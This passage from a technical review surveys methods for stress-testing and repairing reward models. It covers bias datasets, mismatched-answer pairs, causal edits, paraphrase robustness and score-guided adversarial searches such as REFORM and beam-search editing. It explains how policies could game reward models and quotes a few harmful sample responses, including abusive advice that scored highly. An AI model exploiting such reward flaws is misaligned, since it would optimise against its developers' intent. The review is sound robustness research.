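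PreferenceHack mainly tests whether a model can correct a bias after seeing a few examples. The paper's method uses up to 80 examples to adjust a model's internal activations, and it raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on the length part from 1% to 78%. However, a model that simply picked the shorter summary would also do very well on this part. The paper tested only general-purpose models acting as judges, so the scores are weak evidence about reward models trained on preference pairs.

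### Starting from errors that judges make

Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) based the list of biases in *OffsetBias* on real mistakes by language models acting as judges. They ran six models on existing tests and looked for patterns in the wrong choices. They then collected or wrote more examples of each suspected pattern, and kept the pattern only if the models consistently did worse on those examples.

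Six biases passed. Judges favoured long responses and those with concrete details, such as numbers and citations. When a user asked for a summary but forgot to include the text, judges favoured a summary of invented text over a request for the missing text. They also favoured responses that continued a passage instead of doing the task, that followed an instruction inside the passage, or that repeated familiar knowledge when the user had asked for something slightly different.

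Park and colleagues tested whether suspected biases could make a judge choose a wrong answer over a right one. Bullet points and a friendly tone were among the suspected biases that did not. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* later found a strong preference for lists, but it compared responses with roughly the same content. Both findings can be true because a preference for lists can decide between similar responses and still be too weak to outweigh an error.

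Park and colleagues first asked GPT-4 to write wrong answers with a particular bias, but had trouble getting answers that were difficult enough. It worked better to ask for a type of error, such as a wrong fact or a missing part, and let GPT-4 write in its usual style. In one example, the question is how to create an online store. GPT-4 first described the error it would make and why it might seem plausible. It then wrote a detailed answer that names software and payment options but begins by telling the reader to get a physical shop. The good answer is a plain list of steps from an existing dataset. Unlike the legal rewrites, GPT-4's answer is a new text, so it differs from the good answer in much more than the error. This is deliberate, because a judge should learn that a detailed answer can be wrong.

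The researchers removed answers that turned out to be correct and pairs that were easy for two judge models, which left about 40% of the generated pairs. The final dataset, OffsetBias, has 8,504 pairs, including some made with a second method described below. To adjust FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM, one of the reward models that Liu, Bo and colleagues later tested, the researchers trained a new model on OffsetBias plus some of the original data and merged its weights with the old model's.

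The merged model's accuracy on the hard chat pairs in RewardBench rose from 65.1% to 80.7%, while its accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 99.4% to 97.2%. Some of the gain may come from training on pairs that resemble the test, because 419 of the 456 hard chat pairs come from LLMBar, and the second OffsetBias method adapts one used to build LLMBar.

Park and colleagues also wrote 80 test examples of their own, which gave mixed results. Correct choices rose from 7 to 14 out of 17 for length bias, but fell from 11 to 7 out of 12 for familiar knowledge. The samples are too small to show much about any one bias, but the results fit the researchers' own concern that counterexamples to one bias can teach the opposite bias. In OffsetBias, the rejected responses tend to be longer, and GPT-4 wrote most of them.

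### Answering a slightly different question

The second OffsetBias method gets a bad response without asking a model to write badly. GPT-4 writes an instruction that is similar to the original but has a different meaning. It then answers the new instruction as well as it can, and that answer becomes the rejected response to the original instruction. The chosen response comes from a weaker model or an existing dataset.

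For example, one instruction asks for ten ways to save energy. The chosen response is a bare list that begins with turning off the lights. GPT-4 changed the instruction to ask how households can save water, and wrote ten well-explained tips. These tips are more polished and detailed than the chosen response, but they don't follow the original instruction.

Such pairs were very hard for older judges. According to Park and colleagues, GPT-3.5 was right on 80.5% of LLMBar's natural pairs but averaged only 31.0% across its four adversarial sets, two of which use answers to a different question. The newer reward models in RewardHackBench did better, scoring between 45% and 90% on LLMBar's 134 pairs with an answer to a neighbouring question.

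Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, compared this approach with asking directly for a bad answer. They took 20,582 reasoning questions that people had put to chatbots and used the language model Mixtral to write both the good answers and the answers to altered questions. Training Llama-3-70B as a judge on these pairs raised its RewardBench score from 75.4 to 83.8, compared with 80.7 when they asked for bad answers directly. As with the biased wrong answers that were hard to get from GPT-4, the likely reason is that a model told to write badly tends to do so in obvious ways, while its answer to another question can be as good as it can make it.

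After five rounds of training, the score reached 88.3 without any human-labelled preference pairs. Wang and colleagues also tried combining the synthetic pairs with human-labelled ones.

The method fails when the altered question isn't different enough from the original. In one example from the paper, the question is the difference in percentage between 16,200 and 12,000. Both responses do the same calculation and get 35%, but one calls the result a "percentage difference" and the other a "percentage increase". One response is still labeled better, and the judge's explanation justifies the label by the choice of words, so at best the pair teaches a preference for one phrase.

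Park and colleagues had GPT-4 check that the two instructions called for different things. Wang and colleagues instead sampled 15 judgments of each pair and dropped the pair only if all 15 disagreed with the label. This removes pairs that the judge consistently rates against the label, but it removes few ties. A judge guessing at random would match the label at least once in 15 guesses more than 99.99% of the time.

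### What a list of flaws can miss

The main objection to all these methods is that they only find flaws somebody thought of. None of the lists above includes missing punctuation or random text, which the automated search by Bukharin and colleagues found. Park and colleagues started from observed errors, which relies less on imagination but can only find errors that show up on existing tests. They say their list is not exhaustive.

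This would matter less if fixing the listed flaws also fixed others. Liu, Bo and colleagues provide some evidence on this with their repair method, HARVE, which changes the weights that turn a reward model's internal representation of a response into a score. For each model's worst legal flaws, they compared the representations of good and flawed responses in the pairs the model had misjudged, then reduced the influence of those differences on the score. The gold-preference rate for the chosen flaws rose by more than 20 points on average. The rate for all the other flaws rose by only about 1 point on average and fell in three of the eight models, although the paper's text reports an improvement for all eight.

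The gains carried over more to the hard questions in RM-Bench, a separate benchmark of subtle errors and misleading style. Seven of the eight models improved, one of them by more than 20 points. But this test was not fully independent, because the researchers considered RM-Bench results when deciding how strongly to edit each model.

Although the coverage is narrow, a developer learns what kind of mistake a reward model makes. The two smallest models in RewardHackBench have similar averages, 68% and 70%, but nearly opposite weaknesses. The Skywork model, with 0.6 billion parameters, got 34% of the invented-source pairs and 94% of the slanted-reasoning pairs right. The InternLM2 model, with 1.8 billion, got 94% of the invented-source pairs and 51% of the slanted-reasoning pairs right. These gaps are far larger than the margin of error. A developer who saw only the averages might add invented-source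 pairs to the InternLM2 model's training data, even though it already handles them well.

Even so, the name of a flaw only partly explains an error. Liu, Bo and colleagues split the differences that HARVE removes into a part related to general style, such as elaboration and confidence, and a part specific to each flaw. Removing only the style part lowered performance on the targeted flaws by an average of 0.8 points, removing only the flaw-specific part raised it by 5.3, and removing the full difference raised it by 16.7. A reward model that prefers an answer with a fake citation may thus be responding to the citation and the authoritative style together, and training it only to distrust citations may leave much of the error in place.

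A high score on a list of flaws is therefore weak evidence that a policy couldn't game the reward model, because a policy in training isn't limited to those flaws. A low score is much more informative because it identifies a specific error, such as the one in GRM's result on removed caveats, which a policy could exploit just by sounding more certain. Researchers can later reuse the same pairs to check whether a fix worked.

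## Pairs made from mismatched answers, ties and paraphrases

A developer who plants a flaw in a response has to think of the flaw and then check that it made the response worse. Other methods avoid both steps by labeling a pair according to how its two texts are related. A response to the right prompt should score higher than a response to a different prompt, two responses to the wrong prompt should tie, and a paraphrase should score the same as its original. These labels take little work because nobody has to judge quality, but each depends on an assumption that can fail.

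### Answers borrowed from other prompts

*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "artefacts" for features of a response that a reader can see without reading the prompt, such as its length, bold type or a stock opening. If 80% of the chosen responses in a dataset are longer than the rejected ones, a reward model can reach 80% accuracy just by counting tokens. Nearly every response in an ordinary dataset is on topic, so the model loses little accuracy by ignoring the prompt.

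Their argument for a remedy is causal. If the better response in every pair also has more of the artefact, the labels can't show whether quality or the artefact determined the preference, as with the answer about South Africa's president that was both correct and longer. Pairing the same two responses with a different prompt changes how well each one answers it but leaves the artefact unchanged. A reward model that still prefers the longer response is relying on length.

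Liu, Xiong and colleagues build such pairs by matching each example in the dataset with two others at random. Each prompt then has six responses, two of its own and four written for other prompts, which can form 15 pairs. One is the original pair. Eight combine one of the prompt's own responses with one written for another prompt, and the prompt's own response wins even if it was the rejected response in the original pair. The last six combine two responses written for other prompts and count as ties. In the eight mixed pairs, the winner and the loser are equally likely to be a chosen or a rejected response from the dataset, so neither is longer on average and length does not predict the label. The same holds for any other artefact, including ones that nobody has noticed.

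Most responses taken from other prompts are too easy to reject. Liu, Xiong and colleagues therefore ran an ordinary reward model on half of the new pairs and kept those where its predicted probability was at least 0.2 away from the label. They started with 700,000 pairs and ended with 2.4 million, which implies that they kept about a third of the pairs they checked. This filter also keeps some pairs that the model gets right, such as one where it gives the correct response a 75% chance.

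They trained a model that reads both responses together and predicts which is better. Its accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. Accuracy improved most on the hard chat pairs, from 51.5% to 65.6%, but fell on reasoning, from 94.6% to 90.6%. With best-of-64 sampling on the chat prompts of AlpacaEval 2, the average selected response shrank from 2,992 characters to 1,770, and the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 rose from 40.5% to 62.8%.

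Liu, Xiong and colleagues tested an artefact that the method was not designed for. They added "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the chosen responses in the training data, then to some of the candidates in best-of-n sampling. The model trained with mismatched answers selected candidates with this opening less often than the ordinary model did.

They also offer a proof that training on these pairs removes the causal link from artefacts to preferences. But a reward model could fit every new pair perfectly by putting relevance first and using length to decide between two relevant responses. It would still favour length in comparisons between relevant responses, which matter most because a policy seldom gives an irrelevant answer. The shorter responses suggest that real reward models don't fully learn this rule, but the labels don't prevent it.

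The rule for foreign responses can also produce wrong labels. If a prompt asks how to build a weapon and its rejected response explains how, the rule labels that response as better than tips on saving energy taken from another prompt, because the weapon instructions are on topic. Liu, Xiong and colleagues assume that rejected responses are still acceptable, which may be false for some of the safety pairs in their data. Accuracy on safety still rose in their experiment, from 78.5% to 83.9%.

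### Changing one quality at a time

Mismatched answers reveal little about how two relevant answers differ in quality. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) makes this criticism and proposes a method called Crome. For each prompt, a language model names five "causal attributes" that determine the quality of a response. It then improves one attribute of the rejected response or worsens one attribute of the chosen response. Worsening an attribute resembles the single-flaw rewriting described above, except that the language model picks the attributes. Crome also puts pairs of answers, including the edited ones, under an unrelated prompt and labels them as ties.

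One of their examples asks for a table showing two potential causes of global warming. The chosen response explains how each cause warms the planet and notes that there are others. The rejected response has a shorter table and refers the reader to a "Table 1" that does not exist. The five attributes are accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness. In the table below, the question about Australia serves as the unrelated prompt.

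| Pair | Prompt | First response | Second response | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degraded | Two causes of global warming | The chosen response | The same response with less accuracy, so that greenhouse gases "make the sky brighter" | First is better |
| Upgraded | Two causes of global warming | The rejected response made more complete, with how the gases trap heat | The rejected response | First is better |
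| Tie | The capital of Australia | The chosen response | The less accurate version | Neither is better |

The toy reward model from the first section, which gives *a* points for being correct and *b* points for being long, shows why Crome uses both kinds of label. If the degraded response is as long as the original, the margin is *a*. Training on the pair raises *a* but doesn't change *b*, so any preference for length remains. Under the unrelated prompt, neither response is correct, so if one is longer, the margin is *b*. The loss for a tie is smallest when *b* is zero, so training on this pair pushes *b* toward zero.

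In practice, the edits change more than one attribute. The more complete version in the example is also longer, and it drops the reference to the missing table, which the language model had listed as a clarity problem. The language model had put explanations of how the causes lead to warming under accuracy, completeness and clarity, so these attributes overlapped from the start. The labels are still right, but a reward model could learn to predict them from an unintended difference, such as length. Under conciseness, the language model listed the omission of essential details as an improvement. The "more concise" version lost its table header, and an automatic check rejected it. The other nine edits passed.

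The chosen response also makes a mistake when it claims that land reflects less sunlight once the forest is gone. Cleared land usually reflects more. The degraded pair is still valid because the edit adds worse mistakes, such as the claim that global warming has one major cause.

Srivastava and colleagues prove that the error in the learned rewards depends mainly on the number of causal attributes and only weakly on the number of irrelevant features. The theorem assumes that changing a causal attribute leaves the irrelevant features unchanged. They add ties because the edits do change such features, so the theorem describes an ideal version of the method.

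### How much the edited pairs and ties help

Srivastava and colleagues compared Crome with RRM by training reward models on about 60,000 original pairs. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the edits. These are the results for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model when it reads both responses together. The last column is accuracy on pairs with reworded or otherwise altered text, from a benchmark described below.

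| Training | Held-out pairs | RewardBench | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs only | 74.6% | 81.2% | 60.0% |
| RRM | 75.2% | 82.5% | 64.7% |
| Crome | 74.0% | 87.8% | 72.7% |

Accuracy on held-out pairs from the original dataset barely changes, and Crome's is the lowest. A developer who tested only on those pairs would miss a difference of almost 13 points on altered text.

The size of the gain depends on the model and the kind of prompt. Across three base models, each trained as two kinds of reward model, Crome's average on RewardBench was between 1.1 and 5.5 points above RRM's. Crome was ahead by 6.5 to 12.4 points on safety, but behind on hard chat pairs in three of the six comparisons. RRM scored higher on reasoning than ordinary training did in five of the six, so mismatched answers do not always cause the drop in reasoning that Liu, Xiong and colleagues saw.

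RRM uses no outside model to write text, so part of Crome's advantage may come from Gemini's knowledge. When the researchers replaced Gemini with the weaker Gemma-3-27B, Crome's lead over RRM fell from 5.3 points to 2.6 on RewardBench and from 8.0 to 3.2 on reWordBench. They interpret the remaining lead as evidence that the method does more than transfer the rewriter's knowledge. That seems right, but much of the original lead depended on the stronger rewriter.

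The two papers report different results for ties. In the RRM experiments, removing them lowered one policy's length-adjusted win rate from 52.5% to 51.7% and slightly raised its score on another chat test. In the Crome experiments, every version with ties beat the version without them. This may be because the relevant-against-irrelevant pairs in RRM already balance the artefacts, while Crome's edits introduce new ones that the ties have to cancel.

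Ties under an unrelated prompt did best on RewardBench. On reWordBench, the best ties came from rewriting the rejected response to match the chosen one's content while keeping its original style. Srivastava and colleagues found that these rewrites did not match the content perfectly, so some tie labels are probably wrong, but the pairs still helped.

Crome could still be gamed. The responses it selected were harmful on 32.2% of harmful prompts with best-of-2 sampling and on 39.4% with best-of-32. The ordinary reward model had a larger increase, from 32.8% to 42.1%.

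### Paraphrases and other changes that should not matter

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, tested whether reward models keep the same order when the text changes but the better response stays better. They applied 28 transformations to pairs from RewardBench, in three groups:

- **Templates** add text or symbols that should make no difference, such as ten quotation marks on each side, spaces around punctuation, or "and true is true" five times.
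- **Realistic noise** includes typos, a deleted word, paraphrases by a Llama model, and translation into Spanish and back.
- **Changes for particular subjects** include renaming the variables in a program, swapping the format of mathematical answers, and adding a known jailbreak to a harmful prompt.

They mostly compare the ranking of the two responses instead of their raw scores. Quotation marks might make a response slightly worse, but if both responses have them, the ranking should stay the same.

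Ten leading reward models all lost accuracy when the pairs were transformed, often falling below the 50% expected from guessing. The classifier that was most accurate on the original pairs lost first place under 18 of the 28 transformations. In the mathematics part of RewardBench, every correct solution puts its answer in a box and every wrong one puts it under an "Answer" heading. Swapping the two formats reduced one model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%. The format is a source cue, a trace of how a response was produced that lets a reward model guess the label without checking the solution.

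Some transformations may change more than they should. Deleting a random word could remove a "not", and the automatic similarity check might miss the change. Another transformation writes "# bad" after each line of a correct program and "# good" after each line of a wrong one. The correct program still works, but a user could reasonably complain about the comments.

To make a reward model less sensitive, Wu and colleagues trained on paraphrases. Their data has ratings of single responses instead of preference pairs. For a response y with rating s and a paraphrase ỹ, they minimise

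$$(r(x,y)-s)^2+\alpha\,(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y))^2$$

with α = 10. The first term pulls the score towards the rating, and the second pulls the two scores together. They compared this with treating the paraphrase as an extra example with the same rating, which replaces the second term with (r(x,ỹ) - s)².

The two losses can rank the same models differently. Suppose the rating is 4. One model scores the original 3.6 and the paraphrase 3.0, and another scores both 3.0. With the paraphrase as an extra example, the losses are 1.16 and 2.00, so the first model ranks higher. With the matching term instead, the losses are 3.76 and 1.00, so the second ranks higher even though its scores are less accurate.

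The results show the same trade-off. Each cell gives accuracy on the original pairs and then on the transformed ones:

| Part of RewardBench | Ordinary training | Paraphrases as extra examples | Matching term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 93.0% → 80.8% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Hard chat | 70.6% → 54.1% | 67.5% → 54.6% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 79.8% → 72.6% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
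| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 85.2% → 67.0% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

Wu and colleagues emphasise that the matching term roughly halved the drop in accuracy between original and transformed hard chat pairs. Slightly more than half of that improvement came from a 4.2-point fall in accuracy on the original pairs, and the rest came from a 3.6-point rise on the transformed pairs. On safety, the model became more consistent but less accurate on both original and transformed pairs.

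Training on paraphrases helped with transformations that look nothing like paraphrases, but it did not always help with paraphrases themselves. The loss of accuracy caused by paraphrases fell from 5.0 points to 1.4 on ordinary chat, but only from 6.6 to 6.4 on hard chat, and it rose from 4.9 to 5.5 on reasoning. One explanation is that some paraphrases changed the meaning. The two responses in a hard pair may differ in only one small detail, and a language model asked to paraphrase a wrong solution may correct it. Wu and colleagues checked a small number of transformed texts by hand and do not claim that all of them are equivalent to the originals.

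The matching term also improved the responses that best-of-64 sampling selected, with win rates of up to 59% against the ordinary reward model. The same Llama model that wrote the paraphrases judged these comparisons, and there was no human evaluation.

### Searching for a paraphrase that reverses the order

The paraphrases in reWordBench are a fairly mild test because nobody selected them for causing errors. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* describes a search for paraphrases that cause errors. At each step, the researchers find the five tokens in each response that most affect the difference in scores, and GPT-4o rewords the text at those positions. They repeat this until the order reverses, up to 15 times. Of the harmlessness pairs that the reward models initially ordered correctly, the search reversed 41% for an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model and 31% to 53% for the other three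 models.

These figures are not comparable with the losses in reWordBench, where pairs that become correct offset pairs that become wrong. The search is also more likely to produce invalid pairs. If each round had a 3% chance of changing which response is better, 15 rounds would change it in 37% of pairs. Stopping when the reward model first reverses its ranking adds to the problem, because the model should reverse its ranking when the better response has become the worse one.

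In one published example, somebody says they feel better when drunk. The better response begins by gently suggesting that they are using alcohol to calm down. After the search, it begins "Wow, it seems like alcohol is your go-to". The advice that follows is much the same, but the opening is more flippant, so a person might like the response less.

The researchers also trained a small correction on top of each reward model to restore the right order. On held-out harmlessness pairs, these corrections fixed 21% to 65% of the reversals caused by paraphrases, compared with 81% to 100% of those caused by added warnings and endorsements. The added sentences came from a short fixed list. When the researchers used sentences outside that list on the Skywork model, the share fixed fell from 81% to 69%.

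Paraphrases have a similar problem if one model writes them all. A classifier trained to recognise GPT-4o's order-reversing paraphrases was right 94.6% of the time on new ones from GPT-4o, but only 72.5% of the time on Claude's. It had probably learned some of GPT-4o's style. A reward model trained on one model's paraphrases could also learn that model's style, so a developer should test it on paraphrases from another model.

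## Searching for errors with the reward model's own scores

Most of the methods described so far start from somebody's idea of what a reward model might get wrong. A developer can instead let the target reward model's scores guide the search for errors. A program proposes many small changes to a response, scores each changed version, and keeps the changes that move the score in the wrong direction, up for a bad response or down for a good one. The scores can't show whether a response is good or bad, so the label has to come from another source.

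REFORM, the method that looks for errors in both directions, labels each response according to the policy that wrote it. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, instead edit responses that a benchmark already labels as rejected. Both studies then retrain reward models on such responses.

### Steering a policy one token at a time

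A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next token from a list of likely ones. In an existing technique called controlled decoding, a reward model scores the options at each step and steers the language model towards good responses. *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025), another version of the paper that introduced REFORM, reverses this technique to find good responses that score too low. At each step, the method takes the five most likely next tokens from a policy trained on the human preferences and steers towards the ones that lower the score. The finished response should still be good, because every token in it was plausible under that policy.

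Finding bad responses that score too high requires a different policy, because a well-trained one rarely has a harmful continuation among its five most likely tokens. Pathmanathan and Huang train a second policy on the preference data with the chosen and rejected labels swapped, then steer it towards responses that the reward model scores highly.

Instead of training these policies, a developer can use the reward model to steer an ordinary language model towards good or bad responses. This takes less work but is circular, because the scores of the model being tested then partly determine which responses count as good.

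Reward models learn from complete responses, but the search needs a score at every token. Ideally, it would average the scores of all possible continuations, but that would take far too long, so REFORM scores the unfinished text as if it were complete. Pathmanathan and Huang cite earlier work in which this shortcut did well in practice, but acknowledge that it is imperfect in theory. In the Australian example, a response that begins with "Sydney" looks wrong, but it might continue "is the largest city, and Canberra is the capital". A low score halfway through doesn't guarantee a low score at the end, so the finished response has to be scored again.

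### A decoding step with three candidates

Choosing the lowest-scoring token every time can produce incoherent text. REFORM therefore adds a term for how likely each token is. Write x for the prompt, y for the response so far, v for a candidate token and π for the policy. To find a good response with a low score, the search picks the candidate that minimises

$$r(x, y\,v) - \alpha \log \pi(v \mid x, y)$$

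where α sets how much likelihood matters. To find a bad response with a high score, it maximises the score plus α times the log-probability under the second policy.

Suppose somebody asks how to break into a neighbour's house, and the policy has written "No, breaking in is" so far. In the table, each word counts as one token, the numbers are invented, and α = 0.5.

| Candidate | Probability | Score | Score - 0.5 log π | Score + 0.5 log π |
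|---|---|---|---|---|
| illegal | 0.80 | 1.5 | 1.61 | 1.39 |
| ILLEGAL | 0.10 | -0.5 | 0.65 | -1.65 |
| ilegal | 0.01 | -0.6 | 1.70 | -2.90 |

The misspelling has the lowest score by a small margin, but it is ten times less likely than the capitalized "ILLEGAL", so the search picks "ILLEGAL" once the likelihood term is subtracted. The next step repeats the procedure from "No, breaking in is ILLEGAL" with five new candidates.

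The last column is there because *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves* prints the minimisation with a plus sign. A plus sign would reward the search for choosing unlikely tokens, which contradicts the stated aim of keeping the text coherent, so it is almost certainly a misprint. Pathmanathan and Huang print a minus sign in a version for a 2026 workshop, and their published code also favours likely tokens.

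The code departs from the formula in another way, though. It turns the scores and the policy's probabilities into two sets of weights, adds them, turns the sum into probabilities, and uses those to pick a token at random. If every conversion uses the temperature of 0.6 set in the code, the candidates in the table have a 32%, 32% and 35% chance of being picked. When one of five tokens has by far the lowest score and the policy gives all five the same probability, the search would pick that token only 57% of the time.

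Sampling this loosely from five candidate tokens would damage the text even without a reward model steering the choice. This may explain why many of the published examples are full of misspellings, such as "CybeaR AttaCK" in one refusal. Some of the low scores may also come from the garbling rather than the steering. Comparing REFORM with random choices among the same five tokens would show how much the steering adds, but Pathmanathan and Huang compared it with two methods that prompt a language model to rewrite the response.

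### Which errors REFORM found

Pathmanathan and Huang trained reward models on two datasets, Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless (HH) and BeaverTails, a safety dataset from Peking University. The first has 42,537 training pairs and the second about 75,000. They took 512 test examples from each, and made one attempt per example to limit the cost. They assessed the generated responses in three ways:

- **Keeping the class.** Gemini rated how harmful each response was from 1 to 5. The closer the rating was to that of the original response, the higher the result, on a scale from 0 to 1.
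- **Mis-scoring.** This is the share of responses that reversed the order when compared with the opposite response in the original pair.
- **Readability.** GPT-2, an older language model, measured how predictable the text was.

The results appear only in charts without printed numbers, so only the broad comparison is clear. REFORM did better than both prompting methods at finding good responses with low scores, but only about as well at finding bad responses with high scores. Considering ten or more tokens at each step instead of five uncovered errors that REFORM had missed, but made the text less readable. The workshop paper's claim that REFORM outperforms such methods at equal budget therefore needs a qualification. "Equal budget" is also hard to interpret, since prompting takes one call to a large model, while REFORM takes several reward-model scores for every token.

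The stronger of the two alternatives was attribute prompting. A language model sees both responses, their scores and an attribute such as clarity, and rewrites one response to be better or worse on that attribute. In the abstract of the version published in July 2026 at ACL, a computational linguistics conference, Pathmanathan and Huang argue that such methods don't scale to new models or data because they need prior knowledge of the attributes that matter. Attribute prompting also had a different task, since its instructions ask for a response that is actually better or worse than the other. When a rewrite makes a bad response clearer and its score goes up, the reward model may be partly right.

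The three measures also omit the most important number, the share of responses that both kept their class and reversed the order. If 80% kept their class and 80% reversed the order, anywhere from 60% to 80% could have done both. The paper's main text defines mis-scoring only for responses that kept their class, but the formula in the appendix counts all responses.

Measuring class membership by closeness to the original response causes another problem. In the cyberattack example, both original responses give instructions, but the "preferred" variant refuses to help. The reward model scored this refusal -1.21 and the original rejected response 2.08, which is a real error. But the refusal is so much less harmful than the original preferred response that it should count as a poor match for its class.

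The opposite happened with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen reward model. A user asks how to make their partner feel inferior and give up their opinions. Both original responses advise against it and score 0.50 and 0.03. The variant recommends sarcasm, humiliation and even physical abuse, yet scores 4.16. Few people would dispute that it is worse than the preferred response, so this is a clear fooled pair. The variant would still be a poor match for its class, because the original "non-preferred" response was harmless.

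Qwen also gave low scores to refusals written in Chinese, a weakness the search did not find in the Mistral reward models. A developer listing likely flaws in advance might well have missed it. In one example from Pathmanathan and Huang, the user asks in English how to sell LSD to a police officer. The Chinese refusal scored -0.60, while a response with practical tips scored 1.23. The refusal's low score may not be an error, though, because a person who asked in English may not be able to read Chinese. Another Chinese refusal, to a question about loan fraud, breaks down into repeating a word for "ring", so its low score is at least partly deserved.

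### Editing a response that already exists

Tamber and colleagues start with a rejected response and change it a little at a time until the reward model scores it above the chosen one, so they don't need a policy to write the text. They use the same approach on search engines, where the aim is to push an irrelevant document to the top of the results, and they argue that reward models and the models that score documents for search share many weaknesses.

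Their main target among reward models was based on Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters. They took prompts with one chosen and three rejected responses from the benchmark RewardBench 2, dropped any prompt that one of their reward models already got wrong, and sampled 100 of the rest. This left 300 rejected responses to attack. The edits came from several sources:

- **Character and word changes** insert, delete or swap characters, or duplicate, delete or swap words.
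- **Gradient-guided swaps** replace tokens. The gradient shows how the score would respond to a slight change in a token's internal representation, so a program can estimate which replacements would raise the score without testing the whole vocabulary. This method, called HotFlip, needs the reward model's parameters.
- **Masked-model swaps** use a language model trained to fill in blanks, which suggests replacements that fit the surrounding text.
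- **Inserted sentences** add an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia or a collection of web passages.

The table has results for the first three, on a reward model without adversarial training. The averages count each failed attack as 512 steps, the maximum.

| Edit | Share of responses that outscored the chosen one | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Character and word changes | 93.3% | 98 |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 95.3% | 94 |
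| Masked-model swaps | 99.3% | 49 |

Knowing the reward model's parameters gave almost no advantage over making typos, so a company that keeps those parameters secret may gain little protection if outsiders can still get scores from the model. Knowing the parameters did help with the search models. For those that match queries to documents by comparing numerical representations, gradient-guided swaps took 16 steps on average, compared with 34 for masked-model swaps and 63 for character and word changes.

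In the test with inserted sentences, Tamber and colleagues add an unrelated sentence to the chosen response and count a success if its score goes up at all. Each success produces an adversarial pair, because the unrelated sentence makes the response worse. Only 2.33% of insertions succeeded, but each was a single attempt with a random sentence and no search. If every attempt had an independent 2.33% chance, trying 100 sentences on one response would succeed at least once 91% of the time. The attempts probably aren't independent, since some responses will be more vulnerable than others, but we still can't tell much from the low rate about what a determined search would find.

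Tamber and colleagues label edited responses by assuming, without checking, that a rejected response is still worse after the edits. This is usually true, because dozens of typos rarely improve a text. But swapping the two names would make the wrong answer "Sydney, not Canberra" correct, and a masked model could replace "Sydney" with "Canberra" in one step. A higher score would be right in both cases, yet the search would count it as a successful attack. Masked-model swaps may have needed the fewest steps partly because they can correct a response. Judging each edited response again would show how often that happened.

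### How the search budget changes the result

For the three kinds of edit in the table, the search is a beam search that keeps 16 versions of the response at a time. At each step it makes 16 variants of each version, scores all 256, and keeps the best 16 for the next step. Up to 8 of those 16 may be versions from the previous step. Keeping several versions helps because an edit that does little by itself may combine well with a later one, and a search that followed only the single best version would lose it. The search stops when a version outscores the chosen response or after 512 steps.

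Testing many variants per step makes progress much more likely. If 1 in 100 possible edits raises the score, a search that tries one random edit per step makes progress in 1% of steps, and one that tries 256 makes progress in about 92%.

The number of steps matters just as much. Suppose two reward models both score the Sydney answer 5 points below "Canberra", and the best available edit at each step raises its score by 0.1 points on the first model and 0.05 on the second. The order reverses after about 50 steps on the first and 100 on the second. A developer who stops after 20 steps will find no errors in either model and may conclude that both are robust. One who stops after 75 will see a 100% success rate on the first and 0% on the second, which exaggerates the difference between them. A search of up to 512 steps succeeds on both, and comparing how many steps each took shows that the second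 is twice as hard to fool.

Tamber and colleagues report the number of steps for this reason, and warn that a smaller budget can make a reward model look more robust than it is. They add that a defence can still be useful if the search usually succeeds under their budget, because it can force the search to make more edits. The reward model ordered every one of these pairs correctly before the search began, so a 99.3% success rate doesn't mean that it misjudges 99.3% of bad responses.

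By this standard, REFORM is a weak search. It writes each response from beginning to end without revising earlier tokens, and it considers five options at a time. A stronger search might reverse pairs that REFORM fails to reverse, so REFORM's success rate is a lower bound on how often errors exist, provided that the responses it counts kept their class.

### Fluency, access, cost and likeness to a policy's writing

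The table compares the methods on these four points. The entries on fluency and likeness are mostly inferences from how the methods work, because neither study measured these properties for both kinds of search.

| Method | Fluency | Access needed | Scores per response | Likeness to a policy's writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REFORM | Coherent in outline, often misspelled | Scores for unfinished text | 5 per token | Each token is plausible, the whole often isn't |
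| Character and word changes | Falls with each edit | Scores | 256 per step | Low |
| Gradient-guided swaps | Falls with each edit, often to nonsense | Parameters | 256 per step, plus gradients | Very low |
| Masked-model swaps | Each word fits its context | Scores | 256 per step | Moderate after a few edits |
| Inserted sentences | Fluent but off topic | Scores | 1 per sentence | Low |

REFORM needs far fewer reward-model scores per response. A response of 200 tokens takes 1,000 scores, and one of 512 tokens, the published code's default limit, takes 2,560. The beam search takes about 12,500 scores for an average masked-model attack, about 25,000 for character and word changes, and up to 131,072 if it runs for all 512 steps. But REFORM also needs one policy for good responses, another for bad ones, and access to both policies' next-token probabilities. A developer who wants to test a reward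 model once can start editing existing responses immediately. For a developer who wants thousands of training examples, the scores REFORM saves may justify the work of obtaining two policies.

The choice also depends on what the examples are for. If the aim is to prevent gaming, errors matter more when a policy is likely to find them during training. REFORM seems better suited to this because every token comes from a policy's short list, but a response made entirely of plausible tokens can still be extremely improbable. A 100-token response has a probability of about 10⁻¹³⁰ if each token had a 5% chance, compared with about 10⁻³⁰ if each had a 50% chance.

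Under the idealised formula for reinforcement learning, which multiplies each response's original probability by e^(r/τ), the improbable response would need a score 230τ points higher to become equally likely. With τ = 0.1, that is 23 points. The abusive advice about the partner scored less than 4 points above the good response. It also came from a policy trained on reversed preferences, so an ordinary policy would be even less likely to write it. A real policy could still learn a milder version of this error, such as a habit of giving more manipulative advice, without reproducing any of these texts.

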